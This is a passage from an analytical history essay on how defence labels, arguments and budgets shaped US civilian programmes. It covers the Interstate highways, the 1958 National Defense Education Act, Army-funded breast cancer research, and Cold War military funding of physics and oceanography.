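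The members Weingroff quotes on their votes talk about money. John McCormack of Massachusetts, the House majority leader, said after the defeat that everybody wanted a road bill and nobody wanted to pay for it. T. Ashton Thompson of Louisiana, who spoke for Democrats opposed to both taxes and bonds, proposed cutting the network from 40,000 miles to 24,000, which he thought was about what the existing fuel tax could support. Russell Long, also of Louisiana, cast the Senate's only vote against the final bill because he thought motorists already paid enough.

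These quotations are a small sample. Gore's hearings alone lasted 21 days, took evidence from more than 100 people and filled 1,072 pages, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, and there were also the floor debates. Historians who want to know why the 1955 bill failed will naturally quote the members who argued about taxes. A systematic count of the reasons members gave on the floor would be better evidence, but it would still undercount points that nobody disputed, because people rarely make speeches about them. If fear of atomic attack had helped to convince members in the early 1950s that the country needed the network, they might have said little about it by 1955, when the debate had shifted to who would pay.

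The roll calls cannot settle this either, because they record only how members voted, not why. They also come after the committees have done their bargaining, and members who dislike a bill may vote for it once it is sure to pass. The House never voted on a tax-financed Interstate bill under the old name, so nobody knows how many votes the new name added there. Fallon's bill got 123 votes in 1955 and might have got 110 without the new name.

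Still, the vote counts show how large the label's effect would have had to be to change the result. In 1955 Fallon's bill was 85 votes short of a majority, so whatever the label added was far too little. In 1956 the bill passed by 388 votes to 19, and would have failed only if at least 185 of its supporters had voted no. It is very hard to imagine that many members turning against new roads, lower lorry taxes and a protected fund because the network's name lacked the word "defence".

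A better case for the defence label's influence is that it helped to justify a federal role in highways, which was in dispute. When Nixon spoke to the governors in 1954, they were again discussing how to get the federal government to give up its fuel tax, and some wanted it to leave the highway business altogether. The case for spending federal money on city streets was even more doubtful. The American Municipal Association used defence to address this problem, arguing that building evacuation routes was "as much a Federal responsibility as it is a local one". That argument might have persuaded a member of Congress who was uneasy about federal spending on an urban expressway, and the word "Defense" in the network's name would have been convenient to point to at home.

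Supporters had other ways to justify the federal role, however. Washington had helped pay for roads since 1916, and the Clay Committee argued that the federal government should pay most of the cost of the Interstates because the network was "preponderantly national in scope and function". That argument applies to commerce as well as defence.

Byrd, the obvious sceptic, warned in 1955 that the programme was the longest step yet towards concentrating power in Washington, and he spoke of "the iron hand of the federal bureaucracy", as Arcadi reports. By the summer of 1956 he supported it. By then he had obtained taxes instead of bonds, and the Byrd Amendment. He had also asked for assurances that the new roads would not cut through local traffic as some toll roads did, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation history. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the new name helped change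 his mind.

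## What the military asked of the roads

The defence label won few votes, but it could still have changed the roads if the armed services had used it to demand features that ordinary drivers did not need. They made one important demand of this kind, for higher bridges, and got most of what they asked for, apparently at modest cost. The label had little to do with the programme's worst harm, the demolition of city neighbourhoods.

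According to the Federal Highway Administration, the War Department held from the early 1920s that a road network good enough for civilian traffic would also serve defence, with some additions to connect bases and military plants. Military needs alone could not have justified the expense. The department marked the routes it needed on the so-called Pershing map of the early 1920s, but it was content to share roads that other people wanted and paid for.

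Later planners worked on the same principle. *Designating the Urban Interstates* (Weingroff, 2017) reports that the Bureau of Public Roads consulted the War Department in the late 1930s when it sketched the network that became the Interstates, but chose the routes most useful for "ordinary peacetime movements". In 1949 Defense Secretary James Forrestal took much the same view of the main roads into cities. He believed they would serve defence if they served the local civilian economy efficiently and connected to ring roads.

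### The height of the bridges

The principle failed when the military acquired equipment too tall for civilian roads. In July 1956 the Bureau and the state highway officials set the minimum clearance between an Interstate's surface and any bridge above it at 14 feet. They had good reason to think this would satisfy the Defense Department, which had told them in 1949 and 1955 that 14 feet was adequate for most military vehicles.

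After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Defense Department decided that it needed 17 feet of clearance under highway bridges, because some of its larger equipment, such as the Atlas intercontinental missile, could not travel by rail. The states were already building to a lower standard, and the Bureau of Public Roads resisted the change.

They compromised on 16 feet in January 1960. The new minimum applied to every rural Interstate but to only one route through each urban area. Engineers could choose the cheapest route to adapt, even if it took a missile convoy out of its way. The states had to revise all projects still in design or under construction. In March 1960 workers in Michigan used hydraulic jacks to raise the half-finished deck of the Clear Lake Road bridge over Interstate 94 from 14 feet 6 inches to 16 feet 3 inches. This added $18,000 to the cost, according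 to the Federal Highway Administration's *Right of Passage*.

The 1960 instruction did not settle what to do about finished bridges. A survey in 1967 found about 2,650 Interstate overpasses below 16 feet. In 1969 the highway agency, the state officials and the military's traffic command agreed that raising them all would be uneconomical. They settled on a priority network of 26,000 miles, which served about 95 percent of the major military installations and had only 350 low bridges. The states were to raise those when a clear need arose or when they were rebuilding anyway. Elsewhere they would add the extra height only as part of other work.

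The Federal Highway Administration gives a price for the Michigan bridge but no total. As a rough guide, raising all 2,650 overpasses at $18,000 each would have cost about $48 million, or 0.1 percent of the $41 billion that officials by July 1959 expected the whole network to cost. Lifting a finished bridge in use would surely cost more than lifting a half-built one, but even at ten times the price, the total would have been little more than 1 percent of the network's cost. The 1969 agreement also spared the states most of that work. The estimate leaves out the cost of building new bridges two feet higher from the start, which could have been larger than the cost of raising existing ones.

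The higher standard remained after the original reason for it had gone. In 1999 the Federal Highway Administration reported that the military still wanted 16 feet to keep its options open, because nobody knew how big future equipment would be. Such a requirement is hard to argue against, since no evidence about present equipment could show it to be unnecessary.

### Why the military did not get more

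The Defense Department could ask for taller bridges but could not order them. The Secretary of Commerce approved the new standard, the Bureau issued the instruction, and the states designed and owned the bridges. The federal share of the cost came from the Highway Trust Fund, so the Pentagon could not threaten to withhold it. Civilian officials could therefore bargain over the height, exempt most city routes and put off the repairs. But because the Pentagon was not paying for the bridges, it had little reason to ask whether the extra height was worth the cost.

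The military also had limited influence over the routes. The 1956 act added 1,000 miles to the network. After analysing American cities as potential targets, defence officials wanted as much of this as possible to go to roads "both into and around" urban areas with at least 125,000 people. The Bureau gave all 1,000 miles to four routes between cities. It had saved another 1,102 miles by straightening older routes, and it assigned 216 of those to urban areas. For cities without ring roads, it set the population threshold at 200,000 instead of the 125,000 defence officials wanted.

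About a tenth of the new mileage was where the military most wanted it. Major General Paul Yount, the Army's chief of transportation, quickly accepted the plan. He called the lack of ring roads the network's greatest deficiency for defence and said he was pleased that the Bureau was adding some.

The third premise, that the distortion of priorities was acceptable, therefore holds as far as military demands go. But the highways had a defence label with very little defence control, so their history cannot show how much a programme's priorities would be distorted if it accepted both.

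### The demolition of city neighbourhoods

The Interstates did far more damage to cities than to bridge budgets. By the 1970s their construction was displacing 200,000 people a year, and at least 1,600 poor and minority neighbourhoods had disappeared, according to Arcadi. If the defence label caused even a modest part of this, it did serious harm.

The plans for demolition are older than the defence label, though. In 1939 the Bureau's Thomas MacDonald and Herbert Fairbank sent Congress a report that proposed express highways into and through the big cities. They had found that most traffic at a city's edge was local, so a bypass would not relieve congestion. They also saw the roads as a way to rebuild decaying districts, and suggested that an inner ring road could run through the "decadent property" around the business centre. They worried that new buildings and public housing going up in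 the slums would get in the way.

MacDonald was blunter in a 1947 magazine article. He conceded that expressways would destroy many homes during a housing shortage, but said most of the buildings were "of the type that should be torn down in any case". He did say that cities should provide new housing for the people they moved. In the highway act of 1944, Congress had neither provided for such housing nor committed to the city planning that MacDonald and Fairbank thought essential. Officials laid out the urban routes in what Weingroff calls "a statutory vacuum".

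The historian Nathan Connolly, whom Arcadi cites, calls the displacement "intentional", the work of a racist and classist regime that used slogans such as "slum clearance". MacDonald's article supports the claim that it was intentional, at least where the poor were concerned, because he knew whose houses would be demolished and counted their removal as a benefit.

City governments in the mid-1950s mostly wanted the roads too, because their officials hoped highways would relieve congestion and bring business back to the centre, according to Weingroff, in *The Greatest Decade 1956-1966*. Those officials did not necessarily speak for the people whom the roads would displace. The 1956 act required states to hold public hearings on routes through or around towns and to consider the economic effects. But in March 1957 Alf Johnson, executive secretary of the state highway officials' association,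 warned colleagues that if a hearing moved a route, the political reaction could block later attempts to build it, an outcome he said "should be avoided if possible".

### What the money did

The financing made these plans affordable. The 90 percent federal share cut a state's bill for a $10 million city expressway from $5 million under the old equal split to $1 million. The Trust Fund could pay for roads but not for housing or railways, even if a city would have preferred a train line.

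Arcadi calls the result a "tax-and-pave loop", in which new roads encouraged driving, drivers bought more fuel, and the tax on that fuel paid for more roads. This helps explain why construction went on for so long, but probably not why it started in those neighbourhoods. The Clay plan, which relied on bonds, had the same 90 percent federal share and no defence label. If Congress had passed it, the states would presumably have built many of the same urban routes, perhaps sooner. Cheap federal money and officials who wanted to clear the land were enough to bring about the demolition, even without the fuel tax or the word "Defense".

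In 1959 Major General J. S. Bragdon, a retired Army officer who coordinated public works planning at the White House, tried to reverse the policy of running Interstates through city centres because of the cost. The estimate for the network had risen steeply, and urban sections accounted for about 42 percent of it. According to Mertz's *The Bragdon Committee*, Bragdon wanted the highways to pass close to cities but not through them, and thought his new criteria would save between $3 billion and $7 billion. He also pointed out that one rapid transit line could carry as many people in an hour as 40 lanes of freeway.

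Bragdon told Eisenhower that many cities wanted to take "extreme advantage" of the 90 percent federal share to solve their own traffic problems. In the same memorandum he complained that states were often forcing these routes on cities that did not want them, citing Salt Lake City. Both statements could be true of different cities, though Mertz calls them inconsistent. In January 1960 the mayor of Indianapolis said that dropping the whole programme would be better than leaving the cities to cope alone. Leading members of Congress from both parties opposed any cuts. That April the administration announced that it would not abandon any planned route, urban or rural.

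Eisenhower's view is disputed. Notes by Bragdon and another aide record him saying at a meeting that month that routes through congested parts of cities were "entirely against his original concept and wishes". Bertram Tallamy, the Federal Highway Administrator, who was also there, remembered only that the president seemed surprised to learn that Congress had seen maps of the urban routes before it voted. Eisenhower probably knew something about these routes, since his message to Congress in February 1955 had put $11 billion of the $23 billion cost of the Interstates in urban areas, as Weingroff shows. But if the aides' notes are even roughly right, he did not think the urban routes were essential, even though he had warned of atomic attack.

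### Whether evacuation made the difference

A critic could argue that the defence justification deserves more blame than this account gives it. The need to evacuate cities had helped city officials argue for federal money, and it strengthened the case for routes into the crowded centres, where construction would destroy the most homes. The military wanted some of those routes too. Forrestal had recommended limited access or wide strips of land for urban highways, partly so that rubble from bombed buildings would not block them, and wider strips meant more demolition.

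The objection has some force, since nobody can say how many miles the evacuation argument added. But the argument gave officials no reason to choose a poor neighbourhood over a richer one, or over a railway yard. Forrestal thought ring roads in the outer districts might be the most valuable for defence, because tall buildings could make central routes useless in an air attack. With more control, the military might have moved some of the roads outwards.

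Civil defence also came late in the planning. When the Bureau listed seven considerations for choosing the last urban routes in 1955, civil defence was the seventh, though the list may not have been a ranking. The states proposed the routes, and the Bureau consulted the Defense Department and civil defence authorities in the final stages. At a meeting that August, the Defense Department said it was well pleased, mainly because the Bureau had accepted nearly all the ring roads the states had requested.

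Even the government's civil defence chief, Val Peterson, was not relying on evacuation alone. On 11 March 1955, the day General Clay testified to senators about the highway plan, Peterson told other senators that all citizens should build an underground shelter "right now" and stock it with food and water for five or six days. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, he was thinking of hydrogen bombs carried by intercontinental missiles. Missiles would leave much less time to drive out of a city than bombers would.

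When Bragdon threatened the urban routes four years later, Tallamy defended them, in Mertz's account, by citing the traffic in the cities, the planning reports of 1939 and 1944 and the intent of Congress. He did not use the argument that the country needed the routes to save millions of lives.

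## Education and breast cancer research as defence spending

The Interstates gained little from their patriotic name and received no money from the Pentagon. Other civilian programmes better fit the popular story about the highways, in which the name and the money won support. In 1958 Congress passed a law to aid schools and colleges, called the National Defense Education Act. In 1992 it put $210 million for breast cancer research into the Army's budget, though the research had little to do with the Army.

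### Why federal aid to schools kept failing

Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, described the failed attempts to pass federal school aid to the Senate Historical Office in *The National Defense Education Act* (1983). After the war, the baby boom filled the schools, and teachers earned less than refuse collectors. Supporters of federal aid wanted money for buildings and salaries. The Senate passed many bills to provide it, some by two to one, but they all failed in the House. Some never left committee, and others reached the Rules Committee, where Howard Smith of Virginia kept them from a vote.

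The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, opposed nearly all federal money for education. It disliked the taxes and argued that Washington should leave schools to local boards. McClure said that its three Rs were "Reds, race, and religion", and that it raised whichever one suited the occasion. Race was especially effective because when Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York proposed an amendment against discrimination, the bill would lose the southern votes it needed. Religion also divided supporters of federal aid, because Catholics wanted a share for church schools and powerful Protestant groups wanted those schools to get nothing.

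### How the sponsors used Sputnik

Sputnik, the satellite that led the Pentagon to ask for taller bridges, gave McClure his opportunity. He wrote a memo to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, and had Hill's secretary put it on top of the messages waiting for Hill's return from Europe. Hill called the staff in within ten minutes of reading it. The committee had already touched on the idea that the Soviets led in science education during hearings, but now the public was frightened.

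The staff spent the next few weeks asking scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed. Carl Elliott, another Alabama Democrat, chaired the House education subcommittee and worked with the staff, so the two chambers were in effect negotiating before either had a bill. The committee then called eminent scientists to testify, among them Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. McClure recalled that if opponents complained of socialism, the sponsors had Teller and his bomb "to clobber them with".

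The defence argument also helped avert a dispute over religion. As the committee was finishing its work, a Republican asked whether some of the money would go to church schools. According to McClure, who had recently reread the minutes, Senator James Murray replied, "How can you live with yourself for raising that issue at this time?" The questioner let the matter drop. Nothing comparable appears in the accounts of the highway votes, where members kept arguing about taxes however often the administration mentioned atomic attack.

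The sponsors also changed what they were asking for. The act authorized roughly $1 billion over four years, mainly for college loans, equipment for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages, and graduate fellowships. It left out general aid for school buildings and teachers' salaries, the main aims of the failed bills.

Elliott gave up something as well. A former aide interviewed in WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* said he had gone to Congress to create scholarships for college students. Opponents in the House denounced scholarships as wasteful and socialist, and the sponsors settled for loans. McClure thought this was a brilliant ploy. By his account, Elliott's side deliberately narrowed the debate to scholarships versus loans, and once scholarships were defeated, the rest of the bill "swooped through" with hardly anyone having read it. But if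 the aide is right about what Elliott wanted, the ploy sacrificed the scholarships he had gone to Congress to create.

### What the word "defense" achieved

McClure said that he invented the title himself. He was not proud of it as a description, because he thought education was meant to develop the human spirit, "not to build cannons and battleships". He called the title "horrible" but said it worked because nobody could easily attack it. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits McClure with suggesting the title and Hill and Elliott with renaming the bill. It agrees that the new name was meant to improve the bill's chances.

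This is better evidence than anyone has produced for the highways, because a participant says outright that the sponsors chose the word to win support and that it did. But he was hardly a neutral witness, since he was speaking a quarter of a century later about what he considered the best thing he had done in his career, and he admitted that he was bragging.

The education bill is also a weak test of the defence label, because almost everything changed at once. The public was alarmed, the bill left out the most divisive kinds of aid, and the Eisenhower administration had a similar proposal of its own. McClure recalled no basic quarrel with the administration once everyone had accepted the principle. Fallon's highway bill, by contrast, failed in 1955 and passed in 1956 with the same name for the roads, so the name could not explain the difference. The education bill might well have passed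 in 1958 with the same contents and witnesses but a duller title. A school construction bill with the defence title would probably still have faced Powell's amendment in 1956, as the others did.

The defence justification probably mattered more than the label. Teller's testimony and Murray's rebuke would have worked under any title, as long as people were afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union. The title let a member of Congress repeat the argument just by naming the bill, which must have been useful to someone who had voted against federal aid for years and now had to explain a change of mind.

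McClure also made the larger claim that the 1958 act ended opposition to federal aid for education. His interviewer, the Senate historian Donald Ritchie, pointed out that President Kennedy's education bill failed. McClure blamed Kennedy's poor relations with Congress. The big breakthrough for schools, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, came in 1965 under Lyndon Johnson, without a defence label. Its drafters handled religion differently, by tying aid to poor children instead of to school districts, so that pupils at church schools could benefit. McClure said he and a colleague took the idea partly from the GI Bill, which entitled veterans to help with their education. The 1958 act may have made the 1965 act easier to pass, but by then the sponsors had a solution to the church-school problem that did not depend on a foreign threat.

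### Favoured subjects and the loyalty affidavit

The defence justification shaped what schools bought. If the government paid for education because the country needed scientists and linguists, it had little reason to pay for history. Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis*, an exhibition on the period, calls the favoured fields the "national security disciplines".

The act matched what schools spent on equipment, so a school board with $1,000 could buy $1,000 worth of library books or $2,000 worth of scientific apparatus. A speaker in a 1961 Senate debate, quoted in the Congressional Record, described a school with a backlog of scientific equipment and a beautiful library that had no reference books. He said that districts in need of an English teacher would hire a mathematics or language teacher instead because federal money was available. One example in a debate does not show how common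 this was, but the incentive was real, and it arose without any demand from the military.

The loyalty affidavit caused more trouble. Anyone who took a loan or fellowship under the act had to swear allegiance to the United States and swear that they did not believe in or support any organization that taught the violent overthrow of the government. McClure traced the requirement to a Republican staff member's worry about his job. H. Alexander Smith of New Jersey, the senior Republican on the committee, was about to retire, and Barry Goldwater was next in line. The staff member suggested a loyalty oath to Smith in front of Goldwater, hoping to impress Goldwater, who fired him anyway. Hill accepted the oath to get the bill out of committee and told McClure that they would get rid of it later, but the House liked the idea so much that they couldn't.

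Loyalty oaths were common in the 1950s, and Congress might have attached one to an education bill whatever its name. But the sponsors had just presented student loans as a weapon against the Soviet Union, which made it hard for them to argue that a loyalty oath was irrelevant.

Teachers and deans at Harvard, Yale and Columbia were furious. They took the affidavit as an accusation that many of them were working for the Soviet Union, and witnesses from several universities told the committee that the United States was imitating Soviet methods. John F. Kennedy, then a senator on the committee, took up their cause. McClure thought Kennedy was partly trying to win over academics before he ran for president. Kennedy insisted on sending a repeal bill to the floor before anyone had checked whether it had enough votes, and the Senate sent it back to committee. Congress did not drop the affidavit until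 1962, four years after Hill's "later". Kennedy was already president by then, so McClure was mistaken in remembering the repeal as a coup for Kennedy's campaign.

### The wall between defence and domestic spending

The breast cancer programme began with a budget rule in the *Budget Enforcement Act of 1990*, which divided the spending Congress decides each year into defence, international and domestic categories for fiscal 1991 to 1993 and set a separate limit for each. People called the divisions firewalls. If Congress cancelled a $1 billion weapon and spent the money on cancer research, total spending would not change. But if domestic spending was already at its limit, the extra billion would breach it, and the government would have to cancel $1 billion of other domestic spending. To avoid that, Congress could use the saving only for other defence spending or to reduce the deficit.

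This mattered because the Soviet Union had just collapsed. The Defense Department had about $29 billion left over from earlier years for weapons planned before the collapse, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Leverage Research Funding* (2004). The National Breast Cancer Coalition, a patients' group founded in 1991, had sent 600,000 letters to Congress and the White House and was asking for another $300 million for research.

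The domestic budget could not easily supply more money for breast cancer research. For fiscal 1992 Congress told the National Cancer Institute, the main federal funder of cancer research, to spend $100 million more on breast, prostate and ovarian cancer, but it raised the institute's budget by only $30 million. The institute had to cut other cancer research. This set patients with one cancer against scientists who worked on another, and the professional societies lobbied against further increases of this kind.

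Congress had already given the Defense Department $25 million for breast cancer in fiscal 1992. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Review of the Department of Defense's Program for Breast Cancer Research* (1997), the money was for screening and diagnosis among military women and the dependents of military men. It therefore had a recognizable military purpose, unlike the next appropriation.

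### Three votes in a week

On 16 September 1992 Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, proposed to take $4.1 billion from defence for a long list of domestic programmes, including $170 million for breast cancer research. The Senate voted 62 to 36 against waiving the budget rules for it. The next day Senator Alfonse D'Amato of New York tried to move $214 million from the Defense Department to the National Institutes of Health for breast cancer alone. His proposal also failed, by 53 votes to 43.

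On 22 September Harkin tried again, on the defence appropriations bill. This time he proposed to take the money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme, and give it to the Army for breast cancer research. Because the money stayed inside the defence budget, it did not breach the firewalls. The Senate agreed by 89 votes to 4. (The U.S. Senate list of votes describes the transfer as $200 million; the Institute of Medicine gives $185 million, which with the earlier $25 million makes the final $210 million.)

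The same senators voted on D'Amato's amendment and Harkin's second one five days apart. Both took about the same amount of money from defence for breast cancer research. The main difference was that D'Amato's gave the money to a civilian agency while Harkin's kept it with the Army, and Harkin's got 46 more votes. Taking the money from missile defence in particular may have won some of those votes. Still, this comparison isolates the effect of the choice of budget far better than any in the highway story.

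Almost nobody pretended that the Army needed the research. Harkin told the Senate, "Let me make it clear, the Army is not doing this research." He expected the Army to pass the money on, perhaps through the National Cancer Institute. The trade newsletter The Cancer Letter called the arrangement "a new kind of creative financing" in *Conferees Set $1.991 Bil. NCI Budget, Ax Earmark For Breast Cancer* (1992). The administration had threatened to count the funds as domestic spending, so the bill did not mention the institute. It put the Army in charge and asked for a report on, among other things, how the research might reduce the cost of health care for military families. The newsletter's next issue, *Army Will Outspend NCI On Breast Cancer In FY93* (1992), called this wording a "smoke screen".

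The budget device would have been useless without public pressure. Breast cancer survivors filled the halls of Congress and held a vigil on the steps to the Senate chamber, and one senator remarked that this was not the year to treat women unfairly. The device also won over the lobby for cancer researchers, which had fought the proposal to make the National Cancer Institute spend more on breast cancer at the expense of other work. The Army's money took nothing from its members, so the lobby worked with the coalition to get the amendment through. The Army had nearly $73 million more for breast cancer that year than the institute did.

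### How patients came to review proposals

The Army had the money but no system for judging cancer research. Its talks with the National Institutes of Health about sharing the job broke down, so it hired the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to design a system. Under the Institute's plan, panels of scientists first scored each proposal for merit. A second panel of 16 to 18 people then chose among the good proposals according to the programme's aims. Three or four of its members were to represent patients or the public.

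The coalition had asked for something like this from the start. Its president, Fran Visco, told a House committee in 1992 that advocates and survivors wanted "control over the decisions that affect our lives". In 1995 the Army added patients' representatives to the scientific panels as well. When the programme later evaluated the change, both the scientists and the patients thought it had helped. Nearly 1,000 survivors have served on the panels since 1992, according to the Cancer History Project's *Advocacy in Action*, which gives the coalition's account. The Army may have found this easier to accept than the National Cancer Institute would have, because the Army had no established way of reviewing cancer grants.

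In the first large round, researchers sent in 2,668 proposals and the Army funded 433, about one in six. Some of the money went to risky ideas without the preliminary results that an ordinary grant would have required. Susan Love, who had never done research before and could not find money anywhere else, got $148,000 for an unconventional idea that led to devices for collecting cells from the milk ducts.

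The programme's supporters most often cite Herceptin, a drug for breast cancers with too much of a protein called HER2. In 1993 the programme gave Dennis Slamon $1.7 million for a tissue bank and studies of HER2. The grant was a real contribution, though the Institute of Medicine notes that Slamon had begun the work several years earlier with money from the National Cancer Institute and the cosmetics company Revlon.

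### Medical research or military readiness

Other patients' groups noticed, and Congress added money for neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, in fiscal 1996 and for prostate and ovarian cancer a year later. The programmes became known collectively as the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, and their budget reached $1.55 billion in fiscal 2022, according to *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs* (Mendez, 2022). Members of Congress, not the Defense Department, request this money, often on behalf of advocacy groups, and Congress inserts it into the defence appropriations bill.

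The total fell to $650 million in fiscal 2025, including $130 million for breast cancer (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $1.27 billion, including $145 million for breast cancer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Funding for FY2026* (2026). The $1.27 billion was 51 percent of the research budget of the Defense Health Program, the account that pays for most military health care. The number of separately funded programmes rose from 12 in 2025 to 34 in 2026. Lung and pancreatic cancer, for instance, had no programmes of their own in 2025 and received $20 million each in 2026.

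Critics say that the defence budget should pay for military readiness. In 2016 the Senate voted to limit the money to research that protected or restored the health of the armed forces. The final law left out this restriction, but the negotiators complained that Congress had appropriated almost $10 billion since 1992, mostly for work outside the department's core medical mission. A year later they argued that research unrelated to "unique military needs" belonged elsewhere in the government. Spending limits set in 1990 had helped to move breast cancer research into the defence budget. New limits on defence spending in 2011 gave critics a reason to want it removed, because medical research then competed with weapons and training for the same money.

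Defenders of the spending reply that soldiers get breast cancer too. The CDMRP (2025), the office that runs the directed programmes, reports that female breast cancer had the highest incidence rate of the ten leading cancers among active-duty members between 2018 and 2022. The Cancer History Project puts the rate among active-duty women 20 to 40 percent above that of the general public. Jonathan Woodson, then the Pentagon's senior health official, told a House subcommittee that the research had added value to both military and American medicine. Mendez adds that the Constitution allows Congress to appropriate money to an agency whether or not the spending suits the agency's mission.

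The reply shows that the military has an interest in breast cancer. It does less to explain why the Pentagon should pay for research on eczema, coeliac disease and gambling addiction, all of which were eligible in 2026 for a programme that is supposed to be directly relevant to military health. A stronger argument would be that the research is worth having and might not exist otherwise. That depends on what Congress would have done with the money, and the votes of September 1992 suggest that, at least that year, it would not have sent it to the National Institutes of Health.

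Researchers also face uncertain funding, because the money is never part of the president's request and its supporters have to win it again every year. Mendez counts 19 topics that Congress funded for four years or less. One was a programme on the genetics of food allergies, which received $4.4 million over two years and produced 17 journal articles. The Defense Department has not made clear whether the findings helped military medicine or whether more work would have been worthwhile.

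### Which element did the work

The two programmes used different parts of what the popular story attributes to the highways:

| | Interstates | Education act | Breast cancer research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence label | In the network's name | In the law's name | None in the programme's name |
| Defence justification | One reason among several | The main argument | Slight in 1992, more prominent later |
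| Defence money | No record of any | None | All of it |
| Defence control | Little | None | Army management, with outside scientists and patients choosing projects |

The defence justification was the main reason the 1958 education act passed, and the label helped to spread it. A civilian department ran the programme on civilian money, so the sponsors could use the defence argument without having to bargain with the armed services. The drawbacks were the subjects they left out and the affidavit. The sponsors also depended on Sputnik, an event they could not arrange. McClure had known about Soviet science education for years but could make little use of it until the launch.

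In 1992 Harkin secured money for breast cancer research by placing it in the defence budget. He needed no patriotic title and openly told the Senate that the Army would not be doing the research. Using the defence budget got around a limit on domestic spending at a time when defence had money to spare. Anyone who wants to repeat this needs a similar gap between the two budgets and a constituency large enough to defend the money every year. The separate limits applied only until fiscal 1993, and the coalition has been lobbying for the programme ever since.

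Neither case shows what happens when the armed services choose the research questions as well as pay for the work, as they did in parts of American physics after the Second World War.

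## How defence money affected physics and microbiology

For more than a decade after the Second World War, the American armed services and the agency that built nuclear weapons paid for most of the country's basic research in physics. Historians still disagree about whether this money misdirected the field. Microbiologists had a similar argument in 2005 about research on anthrax and other possible weapons. In both fields the security money seems to have been largely new, so it took little from other budgets. It probably drew researchers away from other problems, but that effect is harder to measure.

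### Forman's figures

The historian Paul Forman started the argument about physics with a long article, *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, reviewed its figures in a lecture. Forman counted spending on basic research, meaning work with no particular device in view, often done at universities. The American budget for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 percent of it in 1949. The government set up a fully civilian sponsor, the National Science Foundation, in 1950, but the defence share still rose to 98 percent by 1954.

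Forman's percentages include money from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. The commission also paid for most of the big particle accelerators, such as Berkeley's Bevatron, which physicists used to look for new particles. The percentages therefore show who paid for physics better than they show how much of it had a military use.

By a rough calculation, little of this money could have come at the expense of other funding. Suppose the pre-war budget was $1 million, almost none of it from the military. Fifteen years later the budget would be $25 million, with about $24.5 million from defence agencies and $500,000 from everyone else. Even if military funding caused the whole $500,000 fall in other support, physics would have lost about 2 cents for every dollar it gained.

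Forman argued that military funding drew physicists away from trying to understand nature and towards techniques and gadgets that the services wanted. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the maser and the laser, which use atoms or molecules to amplify microwaves or light. Charles Townes of Columbia University thought of the maser in 1951, while chairing a Navy committee on radio waves of very short wavelength. Forman thought that physicists in such fields, who believed they were following their own curiosity, had only "the illusion of autonomy".

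Another historian, Stuart Leslie, reached a similar conclusion about MIT and Stanford. According to Weisel's *Properties and Phenomena* (2008), Leslie called the MIT of the 1950s "a university polarized around the military" and thought military sponsors practically directed Stanford's academic programme.

### Kevles's reply

Three years after Forman published his article, the historian Daniel Kevles objected in *Cold war and hot physics* that Forman's argument assumes a "true" physics from which the military diverted the field. Nobody can say where physics would have gone without the Cold War, so the extent of any diversion is unknown. Kevles thought physics had flourished under defence patronage. Particle physics grew along with fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics, and he described the result as a more diverse science.

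Roger Geiger, who studied university research between 1945 and 1970, also thought that Forman and Leslie exaggerated the harm. In a passage Weisel quotes, he wrote that "the interests of patrons and those of scientists largely coincided", at least in the early years. Townes fits this description, since the Navy wanted shorter waves for its equipment and he wanted them to study molecules.

Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, tested Forman's claim in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that its supporters usually cite. She found from physicists' papers that the people who worked on military devices also worked on fundamental questions. Marlan Scully, her main case, did extensive work on the foundations of physics, and his applied and basic research each helped the other. This is evidence against the view that device work crowded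 out everything else. But one productive physicist can't show what the whole profession would have studied, and Scully might have done still more fundamental work if nobody had wanted the devices.

Military interest could also create a field. According to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, which studies how very intense light behaves in matter, grew out of hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. If he is right, military interest may have diverted effort from other research, but not from nonlinear optics, which did not yet exist as a field.

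Kevles is right that physics has no natural course, but critics don't need one to argue that defence money misdirected research. They can compare what physicists did with what they would have chosen to do with the same money, or with what would have been most useful to the public. If Kevles's objection ruled out those comparisons too, no sponsor could ever misdirect research, however strange its demands.

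The two historians also disagree less than it appears about the results of research. In *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, Heyck and Kaiser (2010) reviewed later histories and concluded that the source of the money did not determine what researchers found. One military-funded project interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Game theory, which researchers developed to study war, became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology. Forman, though, worried mainly about which questions physicists took up, which a sponsor can influence without dictating any answers.

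### Evidence that could decide between them

Scientists' own accounts are not enough to establish how defence money affected their work. Oceanographers often used to say that they "painted their projects blue", meaning that they invented a naval use for work they wanted to do anyway. The historian Naomi Oreskes, who studied the Navy's funding of oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021), thinks they more often painted them white, by claiming afterwards that military needs had not influenced them. Her explanations include self-deception and the scientists' own anti-communism, according to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of the book. If she is right, Geiger's observation that scientists were content with their sponsors is weak evidence. Scientists who spend years on a sponsor's problems may come to find those problems the most interesting.

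Better evidence would be a list of projects that researchers proposed, the military refused and nobody else funded. Oreskes nearly supplies one for oceanography. Jouvenet (2022), in *L'océan sous surveillance*, describes how the Navy paid for measurements of temperature and salinity because these affect how sound travels under water, which matters for finding submarines. The Navy dropped projects that no longer looked useful, even when scientists insisted on their intellectual value. In 1965 an oceanographer proposed to look for the giant squid in its own habitat with Alvin, a submersible that the Navy had funded for deep-sea rescue and salvage. The Navy refused, and a Japanese team announced the first such observation in 2005.

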